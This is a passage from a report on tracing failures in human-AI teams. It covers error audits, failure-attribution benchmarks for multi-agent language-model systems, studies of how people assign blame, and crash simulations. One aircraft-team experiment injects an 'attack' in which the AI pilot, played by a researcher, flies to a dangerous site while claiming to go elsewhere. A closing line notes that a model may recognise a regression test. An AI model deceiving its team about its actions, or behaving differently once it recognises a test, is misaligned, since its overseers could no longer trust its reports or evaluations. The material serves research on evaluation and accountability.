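The audit can count an error only if someone on the team caught it. It would miss a wrong value that remained in the final map, and a careful team could seem to make more errors than a careless one.

The coding study by Tang and colleagues has a similar blind spot, with the opposite effect on the results. They counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to something, so an error that one agent quietly corrected for another would not have counted. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91% needed an explicit correction from the user. This doesn't conflict with the X-ray experiments, where agents were the first to catch 85% of the errors.

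Two independent reviewers could give a rough estimate of how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors in an experiment, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, there were about 100. Together the reviewers found 70, so they both missed about 30. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as two AI models probably would, so a person and a model might make a better pair.

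An AI auditor can miss most faults even after repeated readings. Dong had an auditor read 110 faulty computer programs eight times each, and it flagged only 30% of them. It also flagged 16% of the correct programs. The faulty programs were difficult cases because they had all passed the tests that the auditor could see.

Of the five kinds of record, the experiments had good evidence about the instrument, the agents and who made each decision. The transcripts record who authorized what in unusual detail, since the operator agent asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. The evidence about the scientist is thinner, because messages show what the scientist chose to mention but not which plots the scientist looked at or what went unnoticed. The scientist could also control the instrument directly through its usual software, and an audit of messages could miss anything done that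 way.

All three experiments involved the same scientist, facility and agent platform. The share of errors that the scientist caught first still varied from 9% to 20%, and someone less familiar with X-ray scattering might not have noticed that the peaks weren't there. Luthra and colleagues have published the audit's definitions and instructions, so another laboratory could run it on its own transcripts. The full data are available only on request and subject to the facility's security policy, so it is harder for outsiders to check the original counts.

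## Tests of how programs and people assign responsibility

The audit of the X-ray experiments covered errors that the team caught. When nobody catches an error and the task fails, someone has to work backwards from the bad result to the step that caused it. When researchers test AI models on this task using logs, the models still pick the wrong step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones. Psychologists have tested whom people hold responsible when a human-AI team fails, and found that people who don't know who made the mistake tend to shift responsibility towards the human.

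### The decisive error

Most tests of AI models ask for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the usual formal version. Exactly one agent acts at each step of the log. Let Z be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let Zᵢ be the result of correcting step i and letting the run continue from there. The decisive error is then the step

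i* = min { i : Z = 1 and Zᵢ = 0 }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose an office manager asks two AI agents to book a meeting room, and they book it for the wrong day.

| Step | Who acted | What happened | Would correcting only this step have saved the booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Asks for a room for 14 people on "9/3", meaning 9 March, for up to £200 | Discussed below |
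| 2 | Search agent | Recommends a room for 20 and gives the price as £180, although it is £190 | No, the date would still be wrong |
| 3 | Booking agent | Opens the venue's page and corrects the price | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Booking agent | Reads "9/3" as 3 September and enters that date | Yes |
| 5 | Search agent | Has the job of checking the booking against the request, and approves it | Yes |
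| 6 | Booking agent | Pays without looking at the date again | Yes |

The wrong price in step 2 is the first visible error, but the next step corrects it, and £190 was within the budget anyway. Correcting step 4, 5 or 6 would have saved the booking. Step 4 is the earliest of these, so it is the decisive error among the agents' steps.

Some researchers would choose step 5 instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, they treat the failure as recoverable until that agent misses it. A developer could act on either answer by changing how the booking agent reads dates or how the search agent checks bookings.

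When no single correction would have prevented a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. In one case, three agents had to find a missing character in a short computer program. One agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language at step 8, another passed them on at step 9, and a third made up a solution from them at step 12. The method picks step 12, because correcting either earlier step would have helped only partly. But it relies on a language model to predict the effect of each correction. If the task had actually been rerun with complete definitions, the third agent might have had no reason to make anything up.

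*Causal Agent Replay* handles combined errors with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which someone could correct the steps. For the constructed team in the first section, this would assign 5 points to the person and 6 to the machine. These scores don't show that 8 of the 11 points depended on both the person and the machine.

### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on web searches and reasoning problems. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and the logs of these runs average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from systems that people designed, and their logs average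 about 52 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model read a log:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error.
- Binary search: the model chooses which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

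A model reading Ana's log step by step could stop at the wrong price because it hasn't yet reached the correction. In a binary search, one wrong choice at the start permanently rules out the right answer. Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems but becomes harder as logs get longer.

The best method in 2025 identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Wang and colleagues note that accuracy on the exact step was around 15% for logs of ten steps and close to zero for logs of nearly 100.

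Credit for naming the agent is easier to get, because a model can name the right agent for the wrong reason. A model that blamed the booking agent for paying in step 6 would get this credit even though the model had overlooked the misread date.

### What raised the scores in 2026

Newer models account for much of the improvement since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave Who&When logs to recent models with a plain prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 46% and 39%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, which would mean the two models' results on long logs differ by one log. The benchmark had been public for over a year, so some of its answers may have been in the newer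 models' training data.

Fuller records also help with diagnosis. The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. In Ana's case, a reader who sees only that the booking agent entered 3 September can't tell whether it misread "9/3" or received the wrong date from the search agent.

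Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the agents' inputs, their instructions and a working copy of each system. An AI agent that could search these full records found the exact step responsible for the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. It named the right agent in 66% of cases with the full records and 54% with only the outputs. The AI agent was also given the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, it found the exact step in 26% of cases.

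Another approach is to remove irrelevant steps before the model reads the log. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a filter called DuoTrace on successful runs to learn what normal steps look like. In a failed run, it keeps the most unusual 20% of steps, the step that led to each of them and the steps that followed directly from them. Adding it to an existing method called CORRECT raised accuracy at identifying the exact step at fault from 42% to 50% across all of Who&When. But an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, and a filter might discard a wrong step that looks normal, such as a booking agent entering 3 September as a date.

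DCFA, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a dependency graph. A model first lists every suspicious step, then links an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method follows these links in both directions from the step most likely to be responsible. Averaged over six models, it found the exact step responsible in 45% of short logs and 21% of long ones, compared with 32% and 17% for the best earlier method. Following the links raised accuracy by less than three percentage points and increased the time per log from 32 seconds to 300.

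Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the decisive step from the internal calculations of small open models as they read the logs. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters and short logs, the probe found the exact step 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that focus on the failing step and the parts that write the answer, a technique they call grafting. This raised the accuracy of the model's own answers to 30%.

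They conclude that these models contain information about the failure that doesn't appear in their output. Grafting supports this, but the comparison between probe and prompt is uneven. Only the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may partly have learned where annotators tend to place errors in these logs.

The table compares results for the exact step on Who&When.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
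|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 46% | 39% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 59% | 31% |
| DCFA, with the best model for each set | 53% | 24% |
| Probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | 48% | 29% |

The DuoTrace and DCFA results come from models that do much worse than GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain prompt. Using the filter or the graph with a newer model might therefore improve on every figure here.

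### Testing an attribution by replay

The methods in the table suggest what caused a failure but don't check whether they are right. *DoVer* (2025) describes a way to check by turning the suspected cause into an edit, such as a corrected message, rerunning the system from that point and comparing the result with the original run. When Chen and colleagues let their AI agent rerun the systems, its accuracy in identifying the exact step responsible for the failure rose from 30% to 33%.

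One successful rerun is weak evidence that a correction worked, because the agents might have succeeded by chance. Liu and Lu describe a method called ReplayRCA that also reruns the original action as a placebo. Suppose Ana's booking succeeds in 8 of 10 reruns with the date corrected and in 3 of 10 with step 4 rerun unchanged. The correction then raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points. Without the placebo runs, a developer might attribute the full 80% success rate to the correction.

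Replay also needs an environment that someone can run again. *CausalFlow* (2026) checks repairs to coding and maths tasks by running them, but for web browsing it uses a second language model to predict the outcome, so the check is only as reliable as that prediction.

### Planted errors and disputed answers

All these scores depend on the benchmark's answers being right. A 2026 successor, Who&When Pro, is designed to ensure this by using planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes only the 12,326 cases in which inserting a controlled error into a successful run made the run fail. In each case, the planted error was therefore enough to cause the failure.

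Planted errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help to predict the answer. In another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a classifier that read one turn at a time did as well as GPT-4.1 overall. It did better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so their ranking depended on the proportion of each. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some Who&When Pro cases have several acceptable answers, so planting an error doesn't guarantee a single right one.

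*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that several attributions of the same failure can be equally right. Three experts reviewed 289 failed runs, marked every step they thought had led to the failure and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28% and only one marked 56%. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts that they start by writing code.

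The MP-Bench benchmark ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them. A model reads the log several times to produce its own ranking, and its score depends on how well the two rankings match. The score is the sum of g/log₂(k + 1) over the steps, divided by the highest possible sum, where g reflects how many experts marked the step and k is the step's place in the model's ranking. Scores range from 0 to 1.

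Suppose three experts marked step 4 of Ana's log, two marked step 5 and one marked step 6, but a model ranks the steps 5, 4, 6. If g is the number of experts who marked each step, the model's ranking totals 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39. The best possible ranking totals 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76, so the model scores 4.39 / 4.76 = 0.92. On Who&When, the model would score zero for the step because it ranked step 5 first.

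Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Combining one reading from each of three models generally worked better than combining three readings from the same model.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by allowing only one answer. This is only partly convincing. Their score gives credit for near misses, so 0.79 isn't comparable to an accuracy of 50%. Their experts also worked from the logs without rerunning anything, so some of their disagreement may come from mistakes about which changes would have made the run succeed. A rerun could settle those cases, but not a disagreement about what the agents should have done.

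### When a participant can't be rerun

In Who&When, and in benchmarks that follow its definition, the person's request is part of the task and only agents can be at fault. A program judging Ana's log could name step 4, 5 or 6, but not step 1. Yet if Ana had written "9 March" in step 1, the earliest step, the agents would probably have booked the right day. Step 1 is the decisive error only if writing "9/3" was a mistake. If her company's rules say to write the day first, she followed them and the fault lies with the agents.

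An investigator can test the effect of Ana's wording by running the agents many times with each version of the date. But reruns can't show whether a message asking "Book for 3 September?" would have prevented the failure, because that depends on whether Ana would have read it.

The usual substitute is an experiment with other people, in which a random half see the new message. If 80% of those who see it notice the wrong date, the message is probably worth adding, but the result doesn't show whether Ana would have noticed. The evidence that a particular person's lapse caused a failure is therefore usually weaker than the evidence for the same finding about an agent that investigators can still run.

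### A causal model of responsibility

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare the team with a person working alone. In their model, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The blame for introducing such a system is the increase in the probability of failure:

δ = max { 0, P(failure with the AI system) − P(failure with the person alone) }

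They reduce this figure if the AI system makes decisions cheaper.

One approach classifies a single error as inevitable if the person would also have made it working alone, and as avoidable otherwise. It also checks whether the AI system flagged the case, meaning the system asked the person to decide.

| Error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable and flagged | The person who decided |
| Inevitable and unflagged | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for flagging |
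| Avoidable | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for flagging |

In the middle row, the model assigns responsibility for failing to ask the person, which is surprising because asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify this by their standard that AI systems should always consider that a person might be able to help.

One test of the model used a dataset of 5,863 chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI system and a stronger one as the doctor. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and two were inevitable and flagged. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for two errors. More than half of the other 156 would have happened even without the AI system.

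The comparison was easy because the researchers used a network as the doctor and could run it on every image. A real doctor would have to read each scan without seeing the AI system's answer. Unlike a network, a real doctor can also get tired or approve a suggestion out of habit.

The model covers single decisions, but Ana's booking can serve as a test if it counts as one. Here are three versions:

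1. The booking agent books 3 September without asking. Ana alone would have chosen 9 March, so the error is avoidable. The agent and the designer of its rule for asking questions are responsible, which seems reasonable.
2. Ana asks for 9 March, and the agent books that day, but the meeting is on the 10th. She would have made the same mistake alone, so the error is inevitable. Because the agent didn't ask, it and the designer are again responsible, and Ana isn't. That seems wrong.
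3. The agent asks whether 3 September is correct, and Ana clicks "yes" without reading. Alone she would have chosen 9 March, so by definition the error is avoidable. The rule makes "the AI that made the decision" responsible, but Ana made it.

The third version is an interaction failure, which the model doesn't properly cover. Qi and colleagues describe avoidable errors as those that asking the person would have prevented. This leaves out cases where people decide worse after seeing a machine's suggestion than they would have alone.

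### How people assign responsibility

People rarely follow such steps when they judge a failure. In the four experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, participants considered a two-member team that had made a mistake processing bank loans. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another employee. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the first member was fully responsible. About half of the participants imagined being the first member, and the rest judged someone else.

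| Experiment | Mistake | Who was judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Falsified records | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Filing error | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

The human got more responsibility when paired with AI in every comparison, by about 7 to 13 points, but not always most of it. In the first experiment, participants paired with AI divided responsibility almost equally, while those paired with a colleague put more of it on the colleague. Part of the effect may be that people find it harder to shift blame to a machine.

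Participants saw the AI system as less free to make its own choices, and in the second experiment this explained a little under half of the difference. The seriousness of the mistake had no clear effect. Two other explanations failed: that working with AI threatens people's sense of worth, and that people think AI has less of a mind.

The scenarios gave no hint of who had made the mistake, so the experiments show how people assign responsibility without evidence. They didn't test whether seeing a log would change that. All the scenarios were about loans, and participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame.

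In driving, how people divide blame between a human and a machine depends on the kind of error. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) used scenarios in which a car with a main driver and a second driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When one driver wrongly overrode the other, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to step in, both were at fault, but participants blamed the machine less than the human. In the Tempe crash, the machine made the mistake and the human operator failed to step in, and prosecutors charged only the operator.

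Parakh and Feigh (2026) suggest in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* that people can also misjudge which part of a system failed. They had 26 people play a naval game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defence. Each game lasted up to seven minutes, with one decision a minute, and players learned the final score at the end.

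The timing of the defence affected the score most, and sending defenders out late and gradually worked best. The defence adviser instead recommended sending them immediately and in a group. The timing of the attack had little effect on the result, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking later, even when they kept the same defence.

Parakh and Feigh infer misplaced blame from these changes, but players may have made them for other reasons, such as keeping aircraft in reserve after a loss. Every player also had the same delayed result, and a running score was on the screen throughout, so the study can't show that the delay caused the mistake.

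### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people may wrongly hold someone responsible for an action when that person had little control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

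Elish also doubts the assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, she argues that sharing control is more complicated in practice, especially for accountability. An operator with the formal power to intervene may have neither the time nor the information to use it.

People tended to blame the human in the loan experiments and in the driving scenarios with missed interventions, but other evidence suggests that this is not a general rule. The report on the loan experiments cites earlier studies in which people readily blamed an AI system that had made a mistake. The results may differ because those studies mostly treated the system as separate from the person, while the loan experiments presented it as a teammate. In the driving scenarios, when the machine wrongly overrode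 the human, people also blamed the machine more.

Court decisions are mixed as well. A research summary on cur.at gives the 2009 Air France crash and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as examples of moral crumple zones, but the French appeal court held only the companies responsible for the crash. The Key Largo jury assigned more responsibility to the driver than to Tesla, but still held the company partly responsible. Both judgments came years after the crashes, when the courts had much more evidence than the public had at first.

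Elish's argument also requires that the blame is misplaced, which is harder to test. The loan scenarios had no right answer. In the driving scenarios with a missed intervention, the human had made an error, so blaming them was not a mistake in itself. A better test would use failures with a known cause, like the planted errors in Who&When Pro, but in teams that include a person. Participants could assign responsibility first from a short summary and then from the full log, and researchers could measure how far each answer was from the known cause.

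## Repeating failures in simulators and test environments

After a human-AI team fails, investigators can often rerun the machine but not the person. They can replay a recording of the failure, but once the machine behaves differently, the rest of the recording shows events that would not have happened. Suppose a self-driving car drifts towards a cyclist, who swerves onto the pavement. If engineers replay the recording with corrected software, the car stays in its lane, but the recorded cyclist still swerves, now for no reason.

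In an open-loop replay, everything except the part under test follows the recording, while in a closed-loop simulation the other participants respond to what happens. An open-loop replay can show whether new software would have detected a recorded cyclist, but finding out how the encounter would have ended takes a closed-loop simulation. To reproduce a software agent's responses, investigators can run the agent again if they still have the model. To simulate a person's responses, they need either new people or a mathematical model of how people behave.

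### Injecting failures into an aircraft team

A research group that includes Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and Nathan McNeese runs experiments with new people, in which teams of three fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets on the ground. The navigator supplies the route, the pilot flies, and the photographer sets the camera and tells the others whether each picture is good. They communicate only by text. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three of the experiments.

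| Experiment | Teams | Who played the pilot | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | A participant, but researchers told half the teams that the pilot was an AI | Teams that believed this planned less and photographed targets less efficiently |
| 2 | 30 | An AI agent in 10 teams, a participant in 10 and a researcher with a script in 10 | Teams with the scripted researcher overcame the most problems, and the other two groups did equally well |
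| 3 | 20 | A researcher imitating the AI agent | Teams handled display and AI failures better than an attack |

Of these 70 teams, only ten worked with a real AI system. It had a limited command of English, and an ambiguous message could make it malfunction. In the Wizard of Oz method, a person secretly plays the machine, which lets researchers cause the same failure at the same point for every team. But this method can only show how people cope with failures the researchers thought of. In *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system*, Gorman, Demir and colleagues (2019) analysed four unplanned failures.

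In the third experiment, each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The researchers injected three kinds of failure:

- **Display failures:** the pilot's or photographer's screen lost information, such as the distance to the target.
- **AI failures:** the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed, for instance by flying on before the photographer had taken the picture.
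- **An attack:** the pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous and claimed to be going somewhere else.

A team scored 1 if it overcame a failure within the time limit and 0 if it did not. The researchers also scored efficiency at each target, starting from 1,000 points and deducting one for each second spent there and 200 for a bad or missed photograph. For example, a team that took a good photograph after 40 seconds would score 960, or 760 if the photograph was bad or missed. The efficiency score is useful because a team can recover from a failure too slowly to do its job well. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues also used several performance measures in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, which analysed two experiments of this kind. A person played the AI in both.

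As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the AI failures. Practice may help more with display failures, where the remedy is to ask a teammate for a missing number, than with failures of the AI teammate itself.

Teams did poorly against the attack, but the experiment's design makes it hard to tell why. The attack came near the end of the tenth mission, which had 20 targets instead of the usual 11 to 13. The teams may have missed it because it was deceptive or because they were busy. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* focuses on the other two kinds of failure because the attack happened only once.

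### Which communication went with recovery

The researchers distinguish between pushing information (volunteering it) and pulling it (asking for it). Over the ten missions, teams pushed more and pulled less as they learned what their teammates needed. But the best teams both volunteered and requested more information when the AI pilot failed than when a display failed, so asking questions was not a sign of a weak team.

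In the final mission, all three members of one team wrote more during every failure, and the team overcame them all, including the attack. Another team dealt with the display failure, but its navigator sent no messages during the AI failure, and its photographer may not have noticed the attack.

Demir and colleagues also measured how repetitive each team's communication was, based on which members sent a message in each minute. A score of 0% means the pattern never repeated, and 100% means it repeated perfectly. They conclude from the second experiment that teams do best between the extremes, and from the third that more flexible teams overcame more failures. Their two example teams don't illustrate this clearly, because they describe the successful team as more rigid even though it scored 48% and the unsuccessful team scored 54%.

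The experiment's design also partly explains the link between communication and recovery, because teams could overcome these failures only by exchanging information. The link doesn't show that more messages would have helped the crew of flight 447, who could speak to each other and had just over four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact.

The participants came from Arizona State University, and the pilot in the third experiment had a deliberately restricted vocabulary. Current language models converse far more easily, so people may work with them differently. In the first experiment, people changed how they worked merely because they believed their teammate was an AI. Anyone recreating a failure therefore has to reproduce both what the machine did and what the original person believed about it.

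### Replacing drivers in fatal crashes

It would be impractical to recruit volunteers for every traffic situation that a car company wants to test on every version of its software. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, uses a model of a human driver instead.

In 2021, Waymo published simulations of fatal crashes in which its software replaced one human driver at a time. It started with the 107 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and other evidence, without knowing what the work was for. Waymo then excluded crashes involving vehicles or roads that its software couldn't represent, which left 72 crashes. It ran 91 tests on these.

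In 52 of these tests, the software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. This is less impressive than it sounds because, for example, software that stops at red lights can't repeat a crash that began when a driver ran a red light. In the other 39 tests, it replaced the responder, who had to react to that action. It avoided 20 collisions through ordinary driving and 12 through emergency braking or steering. It crashed in four tests, and another vehicle hit it from behind in three.

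The original drivers make a poor comparison because the police reported that many of them were impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore compared the software with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo (2022) describes the model as representing an ideal state for a human driver, though no real driver is always this attentive.

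The model takes the missing driver's place as follows:

1. Waymo's software drives until a conflict begins. The model then takes over at the same position and speed.
2. Analysts mark when the situation first becomes surprising and when the danger is clear. For example, an oncoming car that seemed to be waiting starts to turn left.
3. A formula based on real crashes and near-crashes converts the time between these two points into a response time.
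4. After that delay, the model driver brakes, or brakes and swerves. Deceleration increases by 30 metres per second squared each second up to a maximum of 8.3, so full braking takes about 0.28 seconds to build up.

The delay matters a great deal. At 40 mph, a driver who responds half a second later travels about 29 feet further before braking.

In the 16 responder tests that required emergency action, Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and the model driver avoided ten. Scanlon and colleagues estimated that the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model driver by 84%, compared with the original crashes. The software did better mainly because it responded sooner. In three of its six collisions, the model driver hadn't started to brake or steer before impact.

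A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because the software had the lower estimated risk in all six crashes that the model driver failed to avoid, but all six involved another vehicle turning left. Waymo also supplied the software, the simulator and the model. The results describe software from 2022 or earlier, although the study by Scanlon and colleagues has a scheduled formal publication date of April 2026.

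### A model driver outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from behind an SUV. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimated from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and called the difference evidence of a safety benefit.

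Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that this comparison starts too late. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would already have been more cautious. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that a careful driver might have chosen a different route.

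If Waymo used the NIEON model in the usual way, the model driver was also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. Rough arithmetic shows how much this assumption matters. For a given braking force, the drop in the square of the speed depends only on the braking distance. For the model driver, this drop is 17² − 14² = 93. A driver going 10 mph, with the same braking force and distance, would have hit the girl at √(10² − 93), or about 3 mph, which is slower than the impact speed Waymo reported for its own car.

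For Waymo's car, the drop in squared speed is at least 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is 225, the car would have stopped in time from 15 mph, the limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. These estimates assume that the girl would have been in the same place. They don't show what speed a careful driver would have chosen, which is the central disagreement. Koopman is right about what the model omits, but the model is still useful for judging the braking.

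In June 2026, Waymo introduced a newer model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), which it says can also represent a driver who slows down in anticipation (Waymo, 2026). Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The model repeatedly predicts several possible paths for the other vehicle, at first favouring those that follow traffic rules. As the current plan looks worse, a measure of surprise builds up, and when it passes a threshold, the model chooses a new plan. ReD keeps adjusting as the situation develops, rather than calculating one response time as NIEON does.

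Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human behaviour in three emergencies. They adjusted its settings by hand to match human data from two of them, a vehicle braking ahead and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on the third, a vehicle failing to give way at a junction. ReD closely reproduced many of the human results. But none of these tests resembles a school at drop-off time, so they don't answer Koopman's objection. The model also assumes that the other vehicle doesn't react to the driver, so the simulation is only partly closed-loop.

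### Turning an incident into a test

A failure can happen again after a software fix. Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed.

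The fix may still have helped, because the cars may have driven much further after that date than before it. But the failure clearly continued. A regression test, which developers repeat on every new version, is meant to detect this before the software reaches the road. For the school buses, developers could build one in four steps:

1. **Isolate the conditions.** Recreate the incident and change one detail at a time to see which ones the failure depends on. Land Line reports that in one case six vehicles passed the stopped bus, including the Waymo. If the software was influenced by the surrounding traffic, a test with only a bus might miss the problem.
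2. **Vary them.** Five approach angles, four kinds of lighting, three positions of the stop arm, and traffic or no traffic give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations.
3. **Run many trials.** The number depends on how rare a failure the developers want to detect.
4. **Keep the test.** Run it again on later versions, including those with changes that seem unrelated to school buses.

Suppose a failure occurs once in 100 runs on average. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

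n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developers therefore need 299 runs. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, they need 2,995.

Passing such a test doesn't show that the failure is gone. If a fix only reduced the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the software would still complete 299 runs without a failure about 22% of the time. The runs also have to differ in some way that matters. A simulator with no randomness would give the same result 299 times, which amounts to one trial. The failure rate across the 120 combinations also isn't the rate on the road, where some combinations are much more common than others.

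Developers may also improve the software's performance on the saved cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Hiding some variations from the people who write the fix would help to reveal this. Another problem with AI agents is that a model may recognise the test, as with the evaluation OpenAI built from its July incident.

These numbers are manageable for software but not for teams that include people. Each of the 20 aircraft teams faced the attack once. If a particular failure occurred in one team out of 100, an experiment with 20 teams would have only an 18% chance of producing it. The researchers also couldn't reuse the same people, who would be expecting the attack.

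### Rebuilding real incidents with new people

The most direct way to test an interaction failure would be to recreate a real incident and put new people in the position of those involved. Very few studies seem to have done this, and there is no clear example from 2025 or 2026. RoboTIPS staged invented accidents to test the investigators. The driving-simulator studies behind ReD used typical emergencies rather than recreating particular crashes. Larwood and colleagues look for interaction failures on paper, before anyone builds the system.

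Aviation specialists already put pilots in simulators when past experience is a poor guide to how a crew will respond. But Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the industry has no well-established best practice for checking assumptions about how people and machines will interact. They also point out that little data exists on how people succeed. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of major incidents where pilots prevented a possible catastrophe, and crews had no checklist or procedure for over 45% of those malfunctions. A model based on routine responses would probably miss how crews improvise in such cases.

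One reason for the shortage is probably that these studies need many participants. In the constructed example from the first section, the team failed at rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 12%, and the interaction accounted for 8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 people in each of the four groups, or 800 in all. They would need more people if the failure rates were lower and the interaction smaller.

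A cheaper study could recreate only the second in Tempe when Uber's software withheld braking without alerting the operator, Vasquez. Researchers could give safety operators a long, uneventful trip in a driving simulator, then sound an alert at the start of that second for half of them and at the end for the rest. Comparing the two groups' impact speeds would show whether the earlier alert helps operators in general, but not whether it would have helped Vasquez.

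## Incident registries and legal duties to keep records

Researchers can recreate a real incident only if they know it happened. Public registries collect failures that have come to light, and new laws require some companies to keep logs or report the worst cases. So far, these records contain much more information about the machine than about the person working with it.

### The Agent Incident Registry

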